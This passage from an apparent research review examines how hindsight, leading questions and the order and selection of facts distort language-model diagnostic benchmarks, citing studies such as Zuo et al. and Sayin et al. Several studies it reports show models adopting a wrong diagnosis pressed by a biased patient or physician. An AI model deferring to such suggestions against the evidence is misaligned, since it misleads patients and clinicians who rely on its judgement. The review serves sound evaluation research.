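Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, disputed even the general finding, objecting that Rosenthal and Fode's students had only taken a measurement. Chow argued that a proper experiment compares two conditions, and that an expectation that raised every rating equally would not change the difference between them. To test this, Chow had 20 students show both smiling and sad faces to 146 raters, after leading the students to expect an average of +5, 0 or −5. The gap between smiling and sad faces was 4.06, 4.21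 and 3.33 points in the three groups. These gaps did not differ significantly, and the expectation had no significant effect on the overall level of the ratings either. Clear expressions may leave less room for suggestion than the neutral faces in the original study. Chow's distinction still applies to tests of AI, because a bias that both sides share largely cancels out when they are compared, as in Bazoge and colleagues' comparison of English and French.

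Rosenthal also found that experimenters who were paid extra to get the expected result, or openly told to bias it, tended to get the opposite. Perhaps they were resisting the pressure. An evaluator who worries about hindsight might likewise overcorrect and write a harder prompt than someone who didn't know the answer would.

The wording does matter with children, because interviewers choose their own questions. The psychologists Ceci, Leichtman and White had preschool children play a game resembling Simon Says. A month later, they gave a social worker a one-page report of what might have happened, and the social worker interviewed the children to find out what they remembered. When everything in the report was true, the children recalled 93% of the events correctly and invented nothing. When the report contained errors, 34% of the three- and four-year-olds and 18% of the five- and six-year-olds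 agreed that at least one false event had happened.

The children had played the game and no doubt remembered much of it, but the interviewer's correct beliefs may also have helped them reach 93%, and the score can't show by how much. Only the false report made the interviewer's influence visible. An evaluator who knows the correct diagnosis is always in the position of the interviewer with the accurate report, so the influence produces right answers and nobody has a reason to look for it.

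Leichtman and Ceci (1995), in *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports*, separated the effects of what children hear before an event from those of what interviewers suggest afterwards. A stranger paid a short, harmless visit to 176 children aged three to six. Some children had heard beforehand that he was clumsy, some were later asked repeated questions that presupposed he had damaged things, some experienced both and some neither. The stereotype alone produced a modest number of false reports, the suggestive questions produced more, and the two together produced the most. If models behave similarly, a leading follow-up question would influence the answer more when the case text had already hinted at that answer. For example, an evaluator's later question about a patient's skin would have more effect if the prompt had begun with "her skin has darkened".

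Interviews outside the laboratory can be much more suggestive. *Suggestibility of the child witness* (Ceci and Bruck, 1993) describes the investigation of Kelly Michaels, a nursery worker in New Jersey. One father heard about another boy's accusation and then questioned his own son, telling him that they were best friends and that the boy could tell him anything. The son made an accusation too. An appeals court overturned Michaels's conviction in 1993.

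### Leading questions and the misinformation effect

Adults are less suggestible than preschool children, but the wording of a question can change their answers as well. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other. Only the verb varied between groups. The average estimates were:

| Verb in the question | Estimated speed (mph) |
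|---|---|
| smashed | 40.8 |
| collided | 39.3 |
| bumped | 38.1 |
| hit | 34.0 |
| contacted | 31.8 |

"Smashed" sounds faster than "hit" but states no additional fact about the accident, much as "has darkened" sounds more like a symptom than "looks tanned". The students were also poor judges of speed. Loftus and Palmer knew the true speeds in four of the films, and the students' estimates averaged 37.7 mph for a car travelling at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one travelling at 40 mph. The wording may have influenced their estimates so much because they had little else to base them on.

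In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of a crash. A third then answered the speed question worded with "smashed", a third answered it worded with "hit", and a third were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them said whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 32% of the "smashed" group remembered some, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of the group not asked about speed.

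Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns (1978) put a false detail into the question. Their 195 students saw slides of a red Datsun stopping at a junction and then knocking down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign and half a yield sign. Among other questions, the researchers asked some students whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was at the stop sign, and asked the rest the same question about the yield sign. The students then tried to pick the slide they had seen from a pair showing the two signs. Of those whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. This is the misinformation effect, the change in people's reports of an event after they receive misleading information about it.

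The experiment also shows how hard it would be to notice when a question helps by mentioning the right sign. The group that scored 75% had heard such a question, but no group heard a question without a sign in it. The difference between the two scores therefore combines any gain from the right hint with any loss from the wrong one, and the experiment can't show how large each was.

### Whether the memory changes or only the answer

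Loftus and her colleagues thought that the misleading question had altered what people remembered. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that the results could arise without any such change. Suppose 50 of 100 viewers remember the stop sign and the other 50 never noticed it. Without a misleading question, the second 50 guess, half of them correctly, and 75 people get it right. Now suppose a question mentions a yield sign, and 40 of those who never noticed the sign choose "yield" because they recall the question. The remaining ten guess, five of them correctly, so the total falls to 55 even though nobody's memory of the slides has changed. The total would drop further if some of those who remembered the stop sign chose "yield" because they decided that the experimenter must know better.

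McCloskey and Zaragoza devised a test to distinguish the two explanations. People watched slides of a handyman stealing from an office and putting a hammer in his toolbox, and some then read an account in which the tool was a screwdriver. On the usual test, which offers the hammer and the screwdriver, 72% of people who had read no false detail chose correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. The new test offered the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. If the false account had damaged people's memory of the hammer, the misled group should have done worse on this test too, but they scored 72% and the others 75%. Later researchers found small losses even on this kind of test, so the false detail may impair memory a little, but most of the original effect seems to come from how people choose their answer.

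Only the part of the dispute about answers applies to a language model. A model has not witnessed the patient's illness, so it has no earlier memory for a question to distort. Its medical knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and a prompt does not change them. The facts of the case stay in the prompt while the model writes its reply. A suggestion can still affect its reply in the two ways McCloskey and Zaragoza described: the model may settle an uncertain choice by taking the option that somebody mentioned, or it may defer to a person who seems to know. The comparison with a witness fails when a prompt is slanted by leaving facts out. A witness who has read about a screwdriver may still remember the hammer, but a model whose prompt omits the salt craving can learn of it only by asking.

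### Models that hear a wrong diagnosis

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, measured how far a patient's mistaken belief can mislead a model. GPT-4o-Mini played the patient in 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models under test talked with the patient for three rounds, without seeing the exam text, and then chose one of four options. A neutral patient gave a full account. A biased patient believed throughout in one of the wrong options, usually the most plausible, and emphasised whatever fitted it. The biased patient still mentioned the facts that pointed to other answers, but gave them less weight.

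Zuo and colleagues also gave each finished conversation to o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and had it make the diagnosis instead. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses under both arrangements.

| Model that talked to the patient | Own diagnosis, neutral patient | Own diagnosis, biased patient | o1-mini's diagnosis, neutral patient | o1-mini's diagnosis, biased patient |
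|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 85.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 78.5 | 67.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 78.5 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 78.3 | 65.8 |

Every model lost accuracy with the biased patient, by 7 to 39 percentage points. ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo was not guessing, although its score of 25% is what random guessing would produce. Of its wrong answers, 81% were the diagnosis the patient believed in, compared with the third expected from random errors.

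The last two columns serve a similar purpose to McCloskey and Zaragoza's new test, since they show how much of the evidence survived in the conversation. ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo lost 39 points when it made the diagnosis itself, but o1-mini lost only 15 when it diagnosed from that same model's conversations. Much of the collapse therefore came from how the weaker model used the facts rather than from missing facts. The conversations still accounted for some of the loss, because o1-mini fell only from 87.2% to 85.1% when it talked to the patients itself, far less than when it relied on other models' conversations. The other models may have failed to ask for important facts, or the conversations o1-mini read may have included their agreement with the patient.

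Warnings helped models about as little as they help people. An instruction to watch for bias in what the patient said changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points. Telling the model to consider all relevant medical aspects improved accuracy more consistently, but never by more than 5.5 points.

These patients insisted on a mistaken diagnosis, and Zuo and colleagues caution that the losses may be larger than in many real consultations. The patients also both named a diagnosis and stressed the facts that fitted it. An evaluator who is trying to be fair would only stress the facts, and the experiment does not show how much of the effect would then remain. The neutral patient's facts came from exam cases written by people who knew the answer, so that patient is not a blind baseline.

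### Experiments with right and wrong hints

Like this one, most tests of suggestion on models offer only a wrong answer, because researchers worry about patients who mislead a chatbot. With evaluator hindsight, the suggested answer is the right one. Two studies measured the effects of both right and wrong suggestions.

Kusa, Mosca and Lipani (2023), in *Dr LLM, what do I have?*, took common diseases from a Scottish public health website and had GPT-3.5 describe the symptoms of each in one sentence, in a layperson's words. They then gave each description to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with one of five endings. One was an open question. The others asked whether the user had the correct disease, whether the user had a similar but wrong one, which of those two it was, or which of two wrong ones it was. A reply counted as correct if it kept the true disease among the possibilities.

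With the open question, both models succeeded about 80% of the time. Naming the correct disease raised this by around 10 points, removing about half of the failures. Naming one wrong disease lowered GPT-4's success rate to 68%, and naming two lowered it to 65%, while GPT-3.5's rate dropped more. Offering one right and one wrong disease helped as much as naming the right disease alone, which is perhaps the most useful result for evaluators. A doctor who asks "Could this be Addison's disease, or is it gastritis?" gives the model a list of two diseases that includes the answer, though the question may seem balanced to the doctor.

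But the scoring was lenient. A model asked "Do you think I have asthma?" will nearly always mention asthma, and the reply counts as correct unless it rules asthma out. Kusa and colleagues also accepted vague replies that the symptoms could have various causes. So part of the 10-point gain comes from replies that mention the disease without diagnosing it.

*Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?* (Sayin, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using yes-or-no questions. The 445 questions came from PubMedQA, where a model reads a medical paper's abstract and answers a question about its finding. Before the model replied, a simulated physician gave an opinion, which was always right in one condition and always wrong in another. In other conditions, the physician added a plausible explanation that GPT-4 had written. Each prompt opened with a few worked examples of a physician and a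 model talking, and the researchers tried four sets of examples that differed in how the two agreed or disagreed. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest accuracy, in percent, across the four sets.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | No opinion | Right opinion | Wrong opinion | Right opinion, explained | Wrong opinion, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 79–81 | 83–96 | 14–57 | 97–99 | 0–5 |
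| Mistral | 84 | 43–70 | 85–95 | 87–96 | 50–60 |
| Meditron | 81–85 | 22–97 | 7–79 | 2–100 | 4–99 |

Llama2's score rose by up to 15 points when the physician gave a right answer without reasons, and fell by up to 67 when the physician gave a wrong one. When the physician gave reasons, Llama2 followed the answer almost every time. In another condition, the physician was right only some of the time. With one set of examples, Llama2 scored 71% when the physician was right 70% of the time, 80% when the physician was right 80%, and 92% when the physician was right 95%. It scored 81% on its own. Someone who saw only the 92% would credit the model with the physician's knowledge.

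A right hint did not always help the other two models. Mistral did worse with a right opinion than with none, and better with a wrong one. Meditron showed this pattern or the opposite one, depending on the examples in its prompt. Sayin and colleagues conclude that some sets of examples taught Meditron to contradict the physician, and Mistral seems to have learned to do the same. When a question has only two possible answers, a model that has learned to contradict the physician can get the right answer from one who is always wrong. Prompts without such examples are less likely to produce this reversal. When the physician explained a right answer, Mistral's accuracy rose above its unaided 84% with all four sets of examples.

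### From the loss to the gain

A rough calculation shows what a loss from wrong hints would imply about right ones. Let *a* be a model's accuracy without any hint, and suppose that it adopts a suggested answer with probability *f*, whether or not the suggestion is right, and otherwise answers as it would have done alone. Then

- accuracy with a wrong hint = *a*(1 − *f*), a loss of *af*
- accuracy with a right hint = *a* + (1 − *a*)*f*, a gain of (1 − *a*)*f*.

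A wrong hint can lower an accurate model's score by more than a right hint can raise it, because the model has few errors left to correct. In the simulation by Zuo and colleagues, GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, so *f* would be about 0.10 and a right hint would add less than 2 points. For ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, *f* would be about 0.61 and the gain about 22 points. Its 39-point loss therefore doesn't show that informed prompts inflate scores by 39 points.

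The formula can be checked against studies that measured the effects of both right and wrong suggestions. From the accuracy Llama2 lost when given a bare wrong opinion, it predicts accuracies of 86%, 97%, 95% and 86% with a right opinion on the four sets of examples, close to the measured 84%, 96%, 91% and 83%. For GPT-4 in the experiment by Kusa and colleagues, it predicts a gain of only 3 points from a right hint, but they observed about 10. Lenient scoring may explain some of the difference. But a right diagnosis also fits the symptoms better than a wrong one, so a model that uses the case details at all should adopt it more readily. Assuming a single *f* for both then makes the predicted gain too small.

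This matters more as models improve. All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest, o1-mini, lost only 2 points when the patient was biased. By the formula, such a model would gain almost nothing from a correct hint. But a good diagnostician checks a suggestion against the facts and accepts it only if it fits. A model that did the same would lose nothing when a patient insisted on gastritis, but would still benefit from a hint of Addison's disease whenever it could recognise the disease but would not have thought of it alone.

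## How much depends on which symptoms are mentioned and in what order?

Including the salt craving in the prompt about the woman with Addison's disease gives the reader a new fact. Moving her darkened skin to the front adds nothing, and for an ideal reasoner it should make no difference. By Bayes' rule, two findings A and B multiply the odds of a disease by

p(A and B | disease) / p(A and B | no disease),

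and this ratio is the same whichever finding comes first. The exception is a reader who treats the writer's ordering as a clue in itself, just as the choice to mention a detail can be a clue. Experiments have nonetheless found that order as well as selection affects the diagnoses of both physicians and language models.

### Physicians who read the same facts in a different order

In the 1990s, George Bergus, Gretchen Chapman and several colleagues gave family physicians written cases that differed only in the order of their facts. *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (1998) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 315 physicians in two groups read about a young woman with sudden pain on urinating. Her history and physical examination suggested a urinary tract infection, but her laboratory results did not. After reading only her complaint, both groups put the probability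 of an infection at about 68%. Those who then read the history and examination before the laboratory results ended at 50.9%, and those who read the laboratory results first ended at 59.1%. Physicians who read the history and examination last gave them more weight.

Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, found the same pattern when physicians assessed a patient with a history of lung cancer, a recent brief neurological disturbance and a normal brain scan. The physicians had to weigh a brain tumour against a transient ischaemic attack, a short interruption of the brain's blood supply. They thought the ischaemic attack less likely when the lung cancer was mentioned at the end of the case than when it was mentioned at the beginning. The effect appeared in experienced physicians too, and it appeared whether physicians gave one estimate at the end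 or a new one after each fact, although a well-known theory of belief updating predicted that people who judge only once would favour what they read first.

The order in which physicians read information can change their diagnosis. In Bergus, Chapman and colleagues' *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease* (1995), physicians who read the patient's past medical history last considered it much more significant than those who read it first, and the two groups differed markedly on the most likely diagnosis.

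If the same were true of language models, the informed prompt about the woman with Addison's disease would be badly arranged, because it opens with her underactive thyroid. But in at least two of these experiments, the researchers named the diagnoses and the physicians only judged how probable they were. A model usually has to think of the diagnosis itself, and the facts at the beginning of the prompt may matter more in that task.

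### A distracting detail, early or late

A salient distracting feature is a finding that strongly suggests one disease but has nothing to do with the patient's actual illness. In one case from this research, the patient has stomach cancer. The researchers added that the patient smoked, had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers for arthritis, and had a father with a stomach ulcer, all of which suggest a peptic ulcer. The ibuprofen in the blind prompt about the woman with Addison's disease has much the same effect.

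Mamede and colleagues (2014), in *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?*, gave 72 internal medicine residents twelve cases, six simple and six complex. Each resident saw some cases without a distracting feature, some with one at the beginning and some with one at the end. In the complex cases, the residents were right 43% of the time without the feature, 18% with an early one and 36% with a late one. Mamede and colleagues concluded that only the early feature reduced accuracy. Perhaps an early detail determines which disease comes to mind, and the physician then pays less attention to the rest.

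*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by timing 58 medical students as they read twelve such cases, one of them about Addison's disease. The students took 0.49 seconds per word when there was no distracting feature, 0.44 seconds when one came early and 0.46 seconds when one came late. Only the early feature made a significant difference compared with having none. This fits premature closure, the habit of settling on a diagnosis before considering the alternatives, though the students may instead have skimmed for facts that confirmed their first idea. The researchers had also asked them to work quickly and told them that first impressions are often correct, which could have exaggerated the effect.

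Whether the feature was present affected the students' answers more than where it appeared. Their average score, out of 1, was 0.27 without the feature, 0.11 when it came early and 0.17 when it came late. The difference between early and late was not significant. The students gave the diagnosis that the feature suggested in 13% of cases when it was absent, 33% when it came early and 30% when it came late.

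In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) gave two versions of ChatGPT the cases from the 2014 experiment. The table compares both versions' accuracy with that of the original residents, in percent, averaged over simple and complex cases.

| Version of the case | Residents | ChatGPT 4.0 | ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distracting feature | 54 | 58 | 50 |
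| Feature at the beginning | 39 | 25 | 33 |
| Feature at the end | 44 | 34 | 33 |

ChatGPT 4.0 lost 33 points with an early feature and 24 with a late one. The residents lost less, but the difference between them and ChatGPT was not significant. With twelve cases, the 9-point difference between early and late features amounts to about one case, which is little evidence on whether position mattered to ChatGPT. There is somewhat better evidence that the feature itself mattered, because both versions of ChatGPT did worse with it in either position. The residents' average also fell by 10 points with a late feature, so the original conclusion that late features are harmless seems too strong.

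Schmidt and colleagues also used cases from four other experiments. In two of them, the case described the patient as aggressive, distrustful or otherwise difficult, which points to no particular disease. ChatGPT 4.0's accuracy fell from 67% to 50% in one and from 63% to 50% in the other. In the other two experiments, participants first considered a disease that resembled the ones they would have to diagnose. The residents' accuracy fell by about 15 points, but ChatGPT 4.0's did not fall, even when the researchers asked it to keep the earlier cases in mind. Schmidt and colleagues infer that ChatGPT responds to biasing information only when it is part of the case. If so, an evaluator can influence its diagnosis more through the case text than through the rest of the conversation.

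These experiments give a rough idea of how much hindsight might inflate scores when a case has a misleading detail. A writer who knows that the patient has stomach cancer would probably leave out the painkillers, while a blind writer would probably mention them early. ChatGPT 4.0 would then score 58% on the informed writer's prompts and perhaps 25% on the blind writer's. But the researchers chose each detail because it would mislead. In many real patients, the most striking detail points to the right disease, and a blind writer who mentions it helps the model. The 33-point difference is therefore an estimate for unusually misleading cases, not for a typical test.

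### Facts chosen after reading the whole case

The researchers added misleading details to those cases by hand. Ling instead studied selection among a case's own facts, most of which vary in usefulness rather than being misleading. The experiment splits each case into an initial presentation, such as a young man's painful finger, and a list of single facts that the model does not see at first. It then compares two ways of choosing facts from the list.

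In the arrangement Ling calls foresight, the model receives the presentation and requests one piece of information at a time. A simple program compares the wording of each request with the hidden facts and returns the closest match, if there is one. In the hindsight arrangement, a separate run of the same model receives the presentation and all the hidden facts, but not the diagnosis, and ranks the six it rates most useful. After each request or ranked fact, a fresh run of the model diagnoses the patient from the presentation and the facts released so far. A different model then marks the diagnosis without being told which arrangement produced it.

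The model correctly diagnosed 33.1% of 181 cases after making three requests for information, and 73.5% after receiving the three highest-ranked hindsight facts. It solved 78 cases only with the hindsight facts and five only with the information it requested.

Part of this gap arose because 25.3% of requests returned a fact that the model already had and 16.0% returned no fact, so three requests yielded only 2.09 facts on average. To correct for this, Ling shortened the hindsight list for each case to the number of facts that the requests had produced. Hindsight accuracy fell to 63.0%, still 29.8 points above foresight. About a quarter of the original gap therefore came from the number of facts, and the rest came from which facts they were and the order in which they arrived.

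In one case, a 22-year-old man had pain and swelling in his right ring finger from a torn tendon, known as jersey finger. The first two facts in the hindsight ranking were that his finger had caught in another player's jersey and that he could not bend its last joint. Given those two facts, the model made the right diagnosis. When it had to request information itself, it made six requests and obtained neither fact. It learned that the swelling was getting worse, that the joint was tender and that an X-ray showed swollen soft tissue, and it diagnosed an infection. The matching program contributed to the error by returning the man's blood pressure when the model requested a blood count and inflammatory markers.

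Poor matching does not seem to explain most of the gap, though. In 120 of the cases, Ling replaced the free-form requests with a menu of 103 clinical topics. Accuracy after three choices was 31.7%, the same as with free-form requests in those cases, while the hindsight facts gave 75.0%. More requests did not close the gap either. In the 140 cases with enough facts for twelve rounds, accuracy ended at 47.9% with foresight and 77.1% with hindsight.

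Ling also tested whether a single missing fact could correct a wrong diagnosis. In 114 cases that the model had got wrong after three requests, adding the top-ranked hindsight fact corrected 16.7%, while adding another unseen fact from the same case corrected 5.3%. In a later experiment with 33 cases, the top-ranked fact corrected between 39% and 49%, depending on when the model received it, and the comparison fact corrected between 3% and 9%. The two experiments differ too much to give a reliable estimate of how much one fact helps, but in both, the top-ranked fact corrected several times as many diagnoses as the comparison fact.

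### Changing the facts and changing their order

To separate selection from order, Ling took 100 cases and had the model diagnose each one from four different sequences of facts.

| Facts | Order | Average accuracy over six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Those the model had requested | As they arrived | 34.3% |
| Those the model had requested | Most useful first | 43.7% |
| Those chosen in hindsight | Most useful first | 70.3% |
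| Those chosen in hindsight | Most useful last | 44.3% |

Putting the requested facts in a better order gained 9.3 points (calculated before rounding), and replacing them with the hindsight facts gained another 26.7. Part of the second gain came from having more facts, because the hindsight list always had six, while six requests had produced an average of 3.5 in the full set of 181 cases. Reversing the order of the hindsight facts lost 26.0 points, so order seems almost as important as selection.

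That impression comes largely from how Ling calculated the scores. Let c₁ be 1 if the model is right after one fact and 0 if it is wrong, let c₂ be the same after two facts, and so on. The score for a case is

(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ + c₆) / 6.

This average is higher when useful facts come early, so it does not measure the model's accuracy after reading all the facts. For example, one woman had a dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth that dimples inward when pressed. With the hindsight facts in their original order, the model was right at all six steps and scored 6/6. With the order reversed, it was wrong at the first three steps and right at the last three, so it scored 3/6, even though it still made the right diagnosis once it had all six facts.

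The two hindsight sequences contain the same facts only at the sixth step. At every earlier step, one has released the most useful facts and the other has not. A doctor who pastes all six facts into a single prompt in the wrong order should therefore not expect the model's score to drop by 26 points. That difference is more relevant to interactive tests, where a simulator releases facts gradually and the model may answer before it has them all.

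### What limits these results

Ling included only cases that the model had solved from the full text. The model solved 190 of 320, and further checks reduced these to 181. This restriction favours hindsight, because a selection from a text that led to the right answer will often lead to it too. The accuracies therefore do not measure how well the model diagnoses patients in general.

The hindsight selector was also not given the diagnosis, although it could often infer it. For a man with Valley fever, a fungal infection, the top-ranked fact was a pathology report describing the structures pathologists use to identify the fungus. But when human reviewers checked 100 cases, they flagged a fact in the top six as giving away the answer in only about 1% of their reviews.

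The selector had all the facts but not the diagnosis, so under the formal definition of a blind prompt it was blind with respect to those facts. Its advantage over the model making requests was that it had seen the test results before choosing among them. The 40-point gap therefore reflects that advantage rather than hindsight inflation, which can be measured only when both writers start from the same information. Someone who writes a case from a finished chart may have both the results and the diagnosis, and Ling's experiment measures only the effect of having the results.

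In an earlier screen of ten models, the selector could use a completed diagnosis when choosing which facts to present. The models averaged 86.5% accuracy with those facts and 74.2% with facts they requested themselves. This gap is smaller than the one in the main experiment, but the models had at least six rounds of requests and the cases were different, so comparing the two gaps would not show how much knowing the diagnosis added.

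Ling's paper is also inconsistent about which model produced the main results. The main text names GPT-5.5, but in the appendices DeepSeek V3.2 makes the requests, ranks the facts and diagnoses the patients, while GPT-5.5 marks the answers. The appendices are almost certainly right. They give DeepSeek's exact model identifier and settings, and the checks on the selector use DeepSeek's ranking as the primary one and GPT-5.5's as an alternative. The 33.1% and 73.5% should therefore count as results for DeepSeek V3.2.

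Ling repeated the comparison with four models on 59 shared cases. The table shows their accuracy (%) after three requests or three hindsight facts.

| Model | Requested facts | Hindsight facts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 37.3 | 61.0 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5 | 66.1 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 54.2 | 62.7 | 8.5 |

DeepSeek's gap on these cases was half as large as in the main experiment, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of cases. Gemini, which chose its requests best, had a gap small enough to be due to chance. Better models may depend less on which facts they are given because they request the useful ones themselves. But most tests present a single fixed text, so the model can't request anything.

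### Order effects in older and newer models

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, an earlier study by Hager and colleagues (2024), isolates the effect of order better than Ling's average does, because the models always read all the facts before answering. The researchers used hospital records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or an inflamed gallbladder. They put the patient's history first and tried every order of the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging. Accuracy on a single disease varied by up to 18.0 percentage points for Llama 2 Chat, 7.9 for OASST and 5.4 for WizardLM, three open models from 2023. The best order differed for each disease, so only someone who already suspected the disease could have chosen it.

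Selection mattered too, as these models often did better with one kind of result than with all of them. Llama 2 Chat gained 21.6 points on pancreatitis when it received only the history and laboratory results. Hager and colleagues calculated that if a clinician always supplied the most helpful information for the patient's disease, average accuracy would rise from 58.8% to 72.2% for Llama 2 Chat, from 67.8% to 70.9% for OASST and from 65.1% to 71.8% for WizardLM. These gains of 3 to 13 points are close to a direct estimate of how much a person who knows the diagnosis could raise accuracy by leaving information out. However, they are a theoretical maximum, and much of the improvement came from withholding information that confused weak models.

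Leaving out information can also lower diagnostic accuracy, as Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) found in *MedClarify* when they removed one category at a time, such as the symptoms, past medical history or imaging, from complete cases. When shortening a case, a writer who knows the diagnosis can avoid this loss by keeping the category most needed to reach it, while a writer who doesn't know it may cut that category.

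Newer models seem to weigh the same facts similarly in any order, but the order still affects when they decide to answer. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of 1,050 published cases one at a time. After each fact, a model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. The researchers then reordered only the facts that came before the evidence became sufficient. This changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. A changed outcome meant either a different diagnosis or an answer in one order and none in the other. But when a model was still waiting in both orders when the evidence became sufficient, it assigned nearly the same probabilities to the ten diagnoses in each.

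When Feng and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode in seven of the models, all seven still answered too early in at least 94% of cases. The accuracy of one of the strongest, Qwen3.8-27B, fell from 72.9% to 36.8%. The researchers also inserted either weak or strong evidence for a wrong diagnosis into 318 cases. The strong evidence lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak evidence. The models continued to favour the wrong diagnosis even after receiving all the original facts, much as the residents did when a distracting feature came early.

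Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, showed how much of the accuracy lost when a case is revealed in parts comes from answering early. They divided 1,035 cases into parts and gave them to 11 models, with the diagnostic question either at the start or at the end. On cases drawn from MedQA exam questions, GPT-5-mini scored 95.5% when it saw the undivided text. When it had the question from the start and could answer at any point, its first answers were right 76.5% of the time. When the question came last, it scored 95.0%. Across the models, laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an early answer, and saving them for later avoided accuracy losses of up to 23.3%.

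This seems to contradict Ling's finding that the most useful facts should come first, but the two studies scored different answers. Ling had the model diagnose afresh after every fact, so an early useful fact could only help. Fang and colleagues also scored the first answer a model chose to give, and a striking laboratory result could prompt that answer before the model had the facts needed to interpret the result. An evaluator who knows the diagnosis could exploit either test, but would have to order the facts differently for each.

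Two other studies support the distinction between having the facts and receiving them in a good order. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, found that accuracy fell clearly when models received information in sequence instead of all at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate with full information and lost the most accuracy without it, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 held up better. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let models choose their own questions. The best predictor of a model's accuracy was whether it obtained all the necessary facts, followed by whether it asked in the order that clinical guidance follows. These are correlations, and a model that asks good questions may also be better at diagnosis.

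An early judgement can affect later ones even when the facts do not change. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to estimate the risk that an intensive care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The prompt contained the patient's current data and an earlier risk estimate. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's own estimate by 26.2 points. Larger models may be less easily swayed. Triage notes often contain such early judgements. If the nurse who first saw the woman with Addison's disease had written "probably gastritis" on the intake sheet, a doctor blind to the diagnosis might well have copied the note into the prompt, while a doctor who knew the diagnosis would have had every reason to leave it out.

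## How does hindsight enter tests built from finished medical records?

Researchers mostly build tests of diagnostic AI from the records of patients who have already gone home, rather than from intake sheets. The fullest account in such a record is usually the discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of the stay, when they normally know the diagnosis. A benchmark (a standard set of test cases) built from discharge summaries is therefore based on text written with hindsight.

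### From discharge summary to test case

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, built cases to train and test models that order examinations one at a time before making a diagnosis. Their main source was MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a US medical centre. They gave each patient's record and discharge notes to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the opening case text, a series of examinations with their results, and the final diagnosis. Their instructions restricted the case text to the patient's history before admission and forbade any hint of the diagnosis. But the model wrote the case text with the whole hospital stay in its input, and in the same pass as the diagnosis.

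The model under test may request an examination that the real patient never had. Qiu and colleagues trained a simulator, DiagGym, to supply a plausible result. It generates this result from the patient's profile, which includes the final diagnosis, and from the results so far.

Hindsight also affects how this benchmark scores the choice of tests. DeepSeek-V3 kept the examinations most informative about the final diagnosis and dropped routine ones, and the remaining list became the reference. A model's own list then receives the score

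F1 = 2 × (tests on both lists) / (tests the model ordered + tests on the reference list).

Suppose the reference list for the woman with Addison's disease contains three tests: sodium and potassium, cortisol, and a hormone stimulation test. A model that orders only those tests gets a score of 1. If it also orders an ultrasound, a pancreas test and a test for stomach bacteria, its score falls to 2 × 3 / (6 + 3) = 0.67, even though checking for more common causes of vomiting was sensible on the day of the visit.

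### Which programs have the diagnosis

Benchmarks differ in what their makers give to the program that answers requests for tests. The table compares DiagGym with three others.

| Benchmark | What the tested model reads first | Where test results come from | Does that source have the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic | A brief task naming the main symptoms | A language model with a file of results | No, but the results are those expected for the disease |
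| SDBench | A summary of two or three sentences | A language model with the complete published case | Yes |
| DiagGym | A history written by a language model | A model trained on real records | Yes |
| MIMIC-CDM | The recorded history of the illness | The patient's own recorded results | No, and the makers mask diagnosis names |

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) went furthest in dividing up the information. One model plays the patient and has the symptoms, another has the test results, and only the model that marks the answer has the diagnosis. But GPT-4 had first sorted each case into these parts, and the diagnosis shaped the test results even though the model reporting them is never told what it is. The results are typical of the disease. A patient with a heart attack, for example, has the expected electrocardiogram changes and rise in heart enzymes.

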